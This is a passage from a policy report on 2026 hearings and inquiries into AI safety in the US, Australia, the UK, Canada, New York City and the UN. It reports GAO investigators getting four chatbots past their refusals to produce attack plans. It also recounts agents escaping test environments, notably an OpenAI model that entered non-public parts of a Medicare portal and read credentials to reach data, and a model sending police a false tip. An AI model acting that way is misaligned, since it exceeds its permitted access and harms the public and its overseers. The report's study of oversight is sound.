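Leniency is meant to address a real problem, which Hoefer also describes. A frank report of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it would help other companies avoid the same failure, but it would also help anyone suing the company. Ferguson's position is especially awkward because he sits on the Force, attended the November meeting and runs the agency that is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that reports an incident may reasonably wonder whether the FTC will use the report against it. Federal agencies can agree to be lenient, but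 they can't promise leniency from states or private plaintiffs.

Even a strict duty to report would depend on the company noticing the incident. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate disclosure could have shortened only the time between detection and notification.

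In early November, Michael promised that the Force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers, to give Americans confidence in the companies. Without that confidence, he said, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. By his account, the Force's work is partly meant to keep Congress from legislating. The companies have since set themselves deadlines under the White House accord, including one to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

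### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit agency. It normally reviews federal programmes and takes requests from ranking members as well as committee chairs. This allowed Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, to request an inquiry while her party was in the minority. As ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, she asked the GAO to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI.

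Another member, Texas Republican August Pfluger, sought a separate GAO review of AI and terrorism, according to MeriTalk. In November 2025 the House had passed his bill requiring yearly assessments of the threat from terrorists who use generative AI, but it stalled in the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

GAO worked on Hassan's request from December 2025 to October 2026. For an earlier study of how companies develop generative AI, GAO had read published documents and interviewed the companies. This time its investigators used the products as a customer would, and the companies didn't know about the tests.

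GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how investigators tested the four most-used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). With advice from experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing that would kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario, prompted them in spring 2026, and checked the answers through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

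Each of the four chatbots took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone carry out an attack. Their safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them every time. The GAO didn't disclose its prompts, its methods or which chatbot produced which plan.

One proposed date in the plans didn't match any scheduled event, and some maps were wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The GAO still called the plans "largely viable", though it didn't test every instruction or claim that an attack would succeed.

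The GAO also said that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The agency was worried about speed, because AI had completed in hours plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months.

### How the companies replied

Anthropic challenged the claim about speed, saying that the GAO hadn't measured how much the chatbots helped because it hadn't compared them with what someone could do without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The investigators' estimate is therefore plausible but untested. This is a serious gap, because if the information was already public, the time saved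 is the main reason to think the chatbots made an attack more likely.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO also conceded to Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't show which chatbot is safest.

OpenAI complained that the GAO had not always separated what ChatGPT wrote from what the investigators added. The investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. The GAO pointed to its explanation of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

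Google said the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was formerly called xAI, said paid American accounts like the GAO's pose a lower risk than free or foreign ones, so it moderates them differently. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests that had produced 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has checked that result.

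OpenAI judged that only three of ChatGPT's responses had fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 it reviewed, the failure rate was below 1%. A company can fairly cite that rate as evidence that its safeguards usually work, but the refusals matter little if someone planning an attack can eventually get an answer by persisting. Kevin Walsh, who led the GAO's work, described how many prompts one company had refused or redirected, then said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after".

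### What each kind of evidence can show

Testimony, compelled records and outside tests suit different questions.

| Question | Testimony | Compelled records | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company know, and when? | The witness's account | Dated messages, logs and internal reports | Nothing |
| What will the product do for a determined user? | The company's claims, or an outsider's findings | The company's own test results | Direct evidence, for the versions tested |
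| What can an unreleased model do? | What the witness knows and will say | Internal tests and records | Nothing unless the company gives access |
| Why did the company make a decision? | An explanation that members can question | Reasons people wrote down at the time | Nothing |
| What does the public see? | Usually all of it, at once | Often nothing without a case or a report | What the tester publishes |

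Records are probably the best evidence on the Hugging Face breach, because it happened during an internal test at OpenAI. The GAO could not have found it by using ChatGPT. But a company may hand over thousands of pages without explaining them, and an investigator can miss the important page. Testimony helps most when the questioner has already read the records.

Tests depend least on the company's honesty, but their results go out of date quickly. The GAO tested four companies' chatbots in the spring, finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. By then, all four companies could say that their products had changed. Regular testing would help, but the government has little money for it. The main federal centre for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo.

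Between the report's completion and its release, the November elections made Hassan the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the parent of the subcommittee that held the "Rogue AI" hearing. She announced that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027, would cover AI risks. She also called for stronger safeguards before models are released, regular updates to them, and reports to law enforcement about illegal activity.

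Hassan was already interested in the subject when she asked for the audit. The audit began months before the Hugging Face breach, so she can't have chosen this risk because of news about rogue agents. The audit produced a specific finding, and the election gave her the power to hold a hearing on it.

The GAO's investigators could testify about their tests even if every company declined to appear. But the GAO's public report doesn't identify which chatbot produced which plan, so a senator who wants to question Google about Gemini's answers will first need the GAO or Google to say which answers were Gemini's.

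## Proceedings in other countries, cities and the United Nations

Most frontier AI developers are American, so a parliament in another country can seldom force their executives to attend. Yet on 6 October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian committee in Sydney, less than a week after the company had sent nobody to the "Rogue AI" hearing in Washington. Governments abroad have other leverage because the companies want to sell their products and build data centres there, and some want changes to copyright law.

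| Body | Formal power over the companies | What it obtained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian parliamentary committee | Can summon witnesses but hardly enforce a summons abroad; can only recommend laws | Public evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic, including an apology and an explanation of a late warning |
| UK parliamentary committees | Much the same | Evidence from developers, former employees and regulators |
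| Canadian ministers | Can propose laws, but can't compel a foreign executive to meet them | Meetings with OpenAI, promises, and talks about access to its safety protocols |
| New York City Council | Can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them; can pass local laws | Sworn testimony from four companies |
| UN Security Council | None over companies; can bind governments if no permanent member vetoes | Speeches by three company heads |

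The European Commission has more power than any of these bodies, since it can fine a developer over a model offered in the EU.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia's Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, at the opposition's suggestion and before the government knew about the breach that made the inquiry famous. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), the opposition's statement that day, gave broad reasons such as national security, productivity and living standards, and mentioned no incident.

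The terms of reference were just as broad. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the inquiry, lists 13 areas of focus, including gaps in existing law, control over Australian data, and the use of Australian books, music and journalism to train models. The committee gave the public until 14 September to send submissions and had to report by 30 November. A petition on the campaign site GetUp objected that the submission deadline left only 16 working days. Its author suspected that the two main parties, which held all but one of the committee's seats, had already decided on the findings.

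The breach had happened on 18 June. An OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation environment was looking for figures on public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached medical records or data about individual patients.

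OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address. The message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, then a minister and finally the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Albanese revealed the breach at the UN General Assembly in late September, after the committee's deadline for submissions had passed.

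Sam Altman declined to appear before the committee, so OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon told the 12 members that the company's response was "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Its staff had also treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

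Kwon's most important admission may have been that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. The government had depended on the company to tell it about the breach of its own system. OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had by then warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

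He also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in a way it should not. This had let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He added that OpenAI was checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 and would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach in Australia. Neither company's account came with records the committee could use to check it.

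The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft also sent representatives. Much of that week's other evidence was about copyright. AI companies want Australia to relax its law so that they can train on creative work, and the head of the recording industry's association warned that artists would be "roadkill". Wanting this change gave the companies a reason to keep the committee's goodwill even if they had nothing to apologise for. Australian committees can also hear evidence in private, but accounts of the October sessions describe only what witnesses said in public.

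Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* the next day that it was "disappointing" that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh testified on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any questions. Duniam had a point that outside help is valuable, but it was the committee's job to ask for it. Members had also had less than two weeks to prepare for Kwon's appearance after the news of the breach.

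### What Australia did next

On 12 October, before its final report, the committee wrote to Albanese with advice, citing the Medicare breach as evidence that Australian data needed better protection. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. This condition is a sensible way for a country without a frontier developer to get some control, but it works only on companies that want to train there.

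The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter before the committee sent it. The government later said that its own plans matched the committee's advice, but if ministers influenced that advice, the match is weaker evidence that the committee persuaded them.

Those plans came on 10 November, when Albanese presented 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review of the breaches. The government accepted all of them, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, relaying *The Guardian*. The government said it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation of their models, and that a new safety regulator would enforce the rules. For some recommendations, it agreed only to study an idea, such as a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply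 to companies whose models do damage if they haven't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The committee's final report followed in late November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes what it says about the hardest practical questions:

- Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.
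- Regulators could not use what a company had to disclose in certain incident reports to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties on that basis.
- Parliament would have a permanent committee on AI.

None of this has changed the law yet.

The breach and Kwon's testimony do not account for all of these plans. The government had already announced mandatory AI standards before the committee existed, and had said that legislation was likely early in 2027, as Webb and colleagues noted on 24 August. Twelve days before the committee's letter, Marius Hobbhahn had already asked the US Senate to have evaluators placed inside companies.

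The breach probably contributed more to the proposals on reporting deadlines and criminal liability, which address what OpenAI had just done. It also seems to have sped up the government's response. An earlier Senate committee on AI delivered its final report in November 2024, but the government did not table a response until 1 April 2026, according to the Australian Government (2026). This time ministers announced a plan within a month of the committee's first letter. It is hard to say how much the hearing contributed to that speed, because Albanese's own review was examining the same breach at the same time.

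### British committees ask for a law

The British inquiries were less a response to any single injury. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and members of the House of Lords, published a report on 14 September 2026 that focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions influenced by AI. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that UK law mostly applies once someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than developers. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only with the developers' cooperation, because it has no statutory power.

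The committee called for a single regulator and an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. It wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the proposed bans also covered developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, with the details left to public consultation. The data protection regulator, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

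The report came out two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* presented the two together. The timing helped the report get attention, but Amodei's call can't have prompted a 100-page study published two days later. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the report does cite OpenAI's July incident as an example of AI overriding instructions.

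Ministers sounded sympathetic but made no commitments. Angela Rayner, the communities secretary, told LBC she was pleased that AI companies were talking about threats as well as opportunities. HuffPost Greece, citing the BBC, reported that Georgia Gould, an education minister, said the government had to respond to the risks. In TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, accused the government of lacking urgency and criticised a "wait and see" approach. The government was due to reply to the report by 14 November, but on 17 November Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, still described the reply as pending.

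A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, later made a more detailed demand in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report focused more directly on frontier developers and cited agents that had escaped test environments and entered government systems. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns.

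This committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause risky training or block a release. Seven of its 11 members, including the chair, belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't dismiss the report as an opposition attack. But they can still decline to act on it, because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time for legislation and a committee can't give its own bill priority.

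### Canada's private questioning of OpenAI

A domestic tragedy prompted the proceedings in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company considered telling the police, but decided that there was no imminent and credible risk of serious harm and closed the account, according to Infostart's *A kanadai hatóságok szerint az iskolai lövöldözést az OpenAI megakadályozhatta volna* (2026). She got around the ban with a second account.

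Ministers questioned OpenAI in private. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, met company representatives in Ottawa two weeks after the shooting, and he and three other ministers met Altman in March. "I summoned them because they failed," Solomon later said in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, though a minister's summons to a foreign executive is really an invitation backed by a political threat. OpenAI promised a direct contact for the national police, a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and a way to direct people in distress to local services.

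Solomon most wanted to know how OpenAI decides when to call the police. Software had flagged the account, but human reviewers had chosen not to report it. On 10 April he said Canada's AI Safety Institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said the institute was still working out with OpenAI what it would receive. There was no public record of these talks, so Canadians had to rely on the minister's account, even though he had announced the access too early.

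Solomon also said the government should see OpenAI's information before regulating, because "hard cases make bad laws". His worry was reasonable, but waiting for the information made the timing of new rules depend partly on how quickly the company cooperated. On 29 September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant his government's proposed digital safety bill or a new one.

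The records may become public through the courts instead. Victims' families sued OpenAI in California, and by July British Columbia was preparing its own lawsuit, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). OpenAI has since asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argues that American free speech law should protect conversations with AI as it protects books and video games, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

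### New York City's hearing

On 5 October the New York City Council heard sworn testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reports that the city described the hearing as a first for the country and the world. That claim can only be true if it refers to city councils alone.

Meta agreed to take part in late September. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) that the other three came only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. None of the four sent its chief executive, and all four witnesses appeared by video, which probably made the companies more willing to attend. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

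Menin wanted the New York City Council to pass AI laws, and she also hoped its bills would "spur action by the federal government", The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported. The council was considering ten bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. One would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside checks on some systems before anyone deploys them in the city. Others would give whistleblowers a share of any fines and require that a human be able to shut a system down.

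A city can regulate products used within it, but it has little power over a model being trained in California and cannot slow frontier development. Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, told the council that a "kill switch" might help in the short term but that frontier development needed to slow down.

Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none would. She called their answers "troubling at best", although any number would have been little more than a guess. Jumaane Williams, the NYC Public Advocate (2026), asked a better question when he asked which safeguard each company would oppose most strongly, and why. An honest answer would give legislators information they could use, and if a company avoided the question, that would be on the record.

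The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a digital rights group, urged the council to deal with the harms AI was already causing New Yorkers. A city government may be better placed to do that than to prevent human extinction, since it controls its own agencies' use of AI. It isn't clear how far the ten bills have advanced since the hearing.

### The Security Council

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. France's foreign minister chaired the session, held during the General Assembly's annual gathering. The Council had also met on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

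Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions about AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluations and common global standards for testing models. Delangue wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but he warned that science-fiction imagery was frightening the public. He thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

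Another guest, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race". He said the companies had chosen to race, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

The executives could address governments at the Council with little risk of cross-examination, since members usually respond to a briefing with prepared statements. The Council can impose binding obligations on states, but the United States can veto them. The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Council members disagreed about what to do, and no decision appears in accounts of the session.

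Albanese gained more from the same gathering. He made public a specific complaint against one company, and less than two weeks later Kwon was answering questions in Sydney.

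## What hearings have produced

Jason Kwon's apology in Sydney did not change any law, but it is on the public record, and Australian legislators can quote it when they write one. The US Congress has questioned AI companies every year since 2023 without passing a general AI safety law, while California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier models.

### Five products, from weakest to strongest

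| Product | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Nobody, though anyone can quote it and lying can be a crime | Altman's testimony of May 2023 |
| Company's promise | The company, for as long as it chooses to comply | OpenAI's plans for teenage users, September 2025 |
| Bill | Nobody unless it passes | The GUARD Act on chatbots and minors, October 2025 |
| Agency rule | Companies the rule covers, until the agency changes it or a court strikes it down | The Commerce Department's interim rule on renting restricted chips, November 2026 |
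| Statute | Everyone it covers, until the legislature changes it | The Take It Down Act, May 2025 |

Hearings may not have caused any of these. The Commerce Department's rule addressed a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the rule came out on 16 November, nine days after a *New York Times* investigation of chip sales to China and more than two weeks before Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified in the Senate. Officials may have wanted to act before Congress questioned anyone, but they can't have been responding to Huang's testimony.

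The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and Cruz promoted it at a hearing in Texas the following week.

### Four tests

Hearings and laws on the same subject often appear close together, so it helps to check each case in the same way.

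1. Timing: the measure comes after the hearing. If a long bill appears within days, its sponsors probably had a draft beforehand.
2. Shared text: the measure contains a definition, threshold or remedy that a witness proposed. An unusual one is better evidence than a general call for safety testing.
3. Sponsors' statements: the people who wrote the measure credit the hearing. They often organised it too, so they have a reason to exaggerate.
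4. Earlier work: nobody had already drafted the measure or proposed its main idea.

Work on an idea from before the hearing is the most useful evidence to look for, because it can rule out the hearing as the idea's source. The hearing may still have sped up the measure or won over a co-sponsor. Even if a measure passes all four tests, a lawsuit or an accident that also prompted the hearing may have contributed more to it.

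### The licensing agency

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman suggested that Congress create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. He also suggested safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself, and mandatory audits by independent experts.

Less than four months later, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair and senior Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. It would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body, which could license and audit them. The timing and the main idea are consistent with Altman's testimony having influenced the framework. But the framework also covered risky uses such as facial recognition and would have made it easier to sue AI companies, neither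 of which was among his three suggestions.

Hawley's change of position is the best evidence that the hearings mattered. In May he told Altman that industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and asked why Congress should not let people sue instead. By September he had endorsed a regulator. However, the framework he endorsed also included a right to sue, so it may have been an ordinary bargain between two senators.

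The idea was also older than the hearing. *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed an agency, modelled on American drug regulation, to approve some algorithms before sale. In 2022 Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create a federal regulator of digital platforms. Altman made licensing respectable by asking for it as the head of a leading company.

The framework never became a comprehensive bill. The 2024 Senate roadmap did not propose a licensing agency, and Blumenthal lost his chairmanship when Republicans took the Senate in January 2025. That May, Altman, who had been the best-known supporter of licensing, told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

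Blumenthal and Hawley kept working together, and in September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through the Energy Department's testing programme before release. Blumenthal promoted the bill at the "Rogue AI" hearing a year later.

Altman's other two suggestions, safety standards and outside audits, lasted better than the licence and appear in most of the serious federal proposals of 2026. He deserves only modest credit, because Blumenthal had asked for testing and independent access in his opening statement, before Altman spoke. OpenAI has since moved back towards its 2023 position. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in September 2026.

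### Chatbots and minors

On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism about the harm chatbots do to children. Three parents testified. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. The third parent, a mother from Texas, testified anonymously. Raine and Garcia had already sued the companies.

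| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Utah enacts a law on mental health chatbots |
| 26 August | The Raine family sues OpenAI |
| 2 September | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| Second week of September | California's legislature passes SB 243, on companion chatbots |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots |
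| 16 September | The hearing takes place; OpenAI publishes plans to estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT discusses with teenagers |
| 29 September | Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduce the AI LEAD Act; OpenAI launches its parental controls |
| 13 October | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 243 |
| 28 October | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act |
| 29 October | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
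| December | A House subcommittee advances more than a dozen child-safety bills |

The hearing probably affected when OpenAI announced its plans for teenagers, since the company is unlikely to have chosen that day by chance. But the Raines' lawsuit seems a stronger reason for the decision to change the product than one day of testimony. OpenAI had promised parental controls two weeks before the hearing, a week after the Raines sued, and a lawsuit over a death threatens a company with damages and the disclosure of internal records.

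Character.AI's announcement came the day after the GUARD Act was introduced. The bill would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The company was doing much of what the bill would require before anyone had voted on it. But it also faced several lawsuits and the Commission's questions, and any of these pressures could have been the main reason.

The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Its sponsors introduced it 13 days after the hearing, so they had probably begun drafting it beforehand, and Hawley had favoured lawsuits since 2023. The GUARD Act is more likely to have resulted from the hearing. It appeared six weeks afterwards, two members of the Judiciary Committee led it, and it addressed what the parents had described.

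State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and legislators approved the final text before Hawley's Senate hearing, so the hearing can't have produced the law. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, with extra protection for minors. Garcia had campaigned for it in Sacramento. Her family's loss motivated both the state law and part of the Senate hearing, so a simple timeline could make one look like the cause of the other.

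The House bills are harder to trace. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) says some would require chatbot companies to disclose more or verify users' ages. Many of the narrower bills had support from both parties, but the parties disagreed about two broader ones, partly over whether federal law should override state law. Versions of both were older than ChatGPT. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had stalled repeatedly by September 2026. Neither the GUARD Act nor the AI LEAD Act appears to have become law.

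This hearing was part of one of the more successful episodes in AI policy, judged by what companies did. Within weeks, two companies changed what teenagers could do with their products. They also faced pressure from lawsuits, a regulator and a state legislature that had nearly finished its own bill.

### The House bill that came before the breach

Many of the federal proposals people discussed in autumn 2026 predate the hearings they are now associated with. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check compliance every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that fines could reach $1 million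 per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft so each part could go to the right committee. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

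The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The main provisions had already been public for seven weeks, so they were not a response to the breach. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

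*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's admission, on testing frontier models before release. He must have had it ready. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed on 23 July, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. It could be a direct response to the breach, because a shutdown requirement is much simpler to draft than a testing requirement.

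### The Senate Commerce talks

A separate Senate negotiation came closest to producing a bill that could pass. It involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. As of 10 September, they were expected to introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

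Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measures senators were discussing, based mostly on an unnamed Senate aide and lobbyists. Developers would have a "duty of care", meaning the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model's release, and the company could challenge the decision there. States would be unable to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

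OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he might not sign a bill anyway.

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee vote before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying, "I'm frustrated by that." The "Rogue AI" hearing, the most publicised Senate hearing of the year, took place the next day. Hawley's subcommittee had no part in the Commerce Committee's negotiations over the year's most important Senate bill, and there is no sign that the testimony revived those talks.

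### After the "Rogue AI" hearing

Two proposals appeared on 7 October, a week after the hearing. One, a draft bill from a House Democrat, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Paul Ohm had asked Hawley's subcommittee for something similar, but a week is a short time to write a bill, so work on the draft may have begun before the hearing.

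The other proposal was a set of principles from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Federal standards for frontier models would cover risks including agents "escaping secure testing environments". Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and companies would have to report serious incidents. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide suggested that national security experts should test whether a model can help design weapons, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether agents deceive their operators.

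Cantwell's phrase about escaping agents clearly comes from the summer's incidents, but she could have learned about them outside Hawley's hearing. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored Republican Todd Young's bill directing a federal centre to write voluntary testing standards. Within months she had moved from supporting voluntary testing to supporting compulsory testing, and the breach is the most obvious reason.

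The "Rogue AI" hearing is somewhat more likely to have influenced one part of the autumn's proposals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked senators to make companies disclose information about recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems helping to build better AI systems with little human involvement. Cantwell's principles included incidents of unsafe self-improvement. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, reported that by the end of November Trahan was adding disclosure and audit rules on the subject to the FRONTIER Act. The timing and content of these proposals are consistent with the hearing's influence, but the companies had been talking about self-improvement for months, so legislators could have heard about it elsewhere.

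### Amodei's five rules

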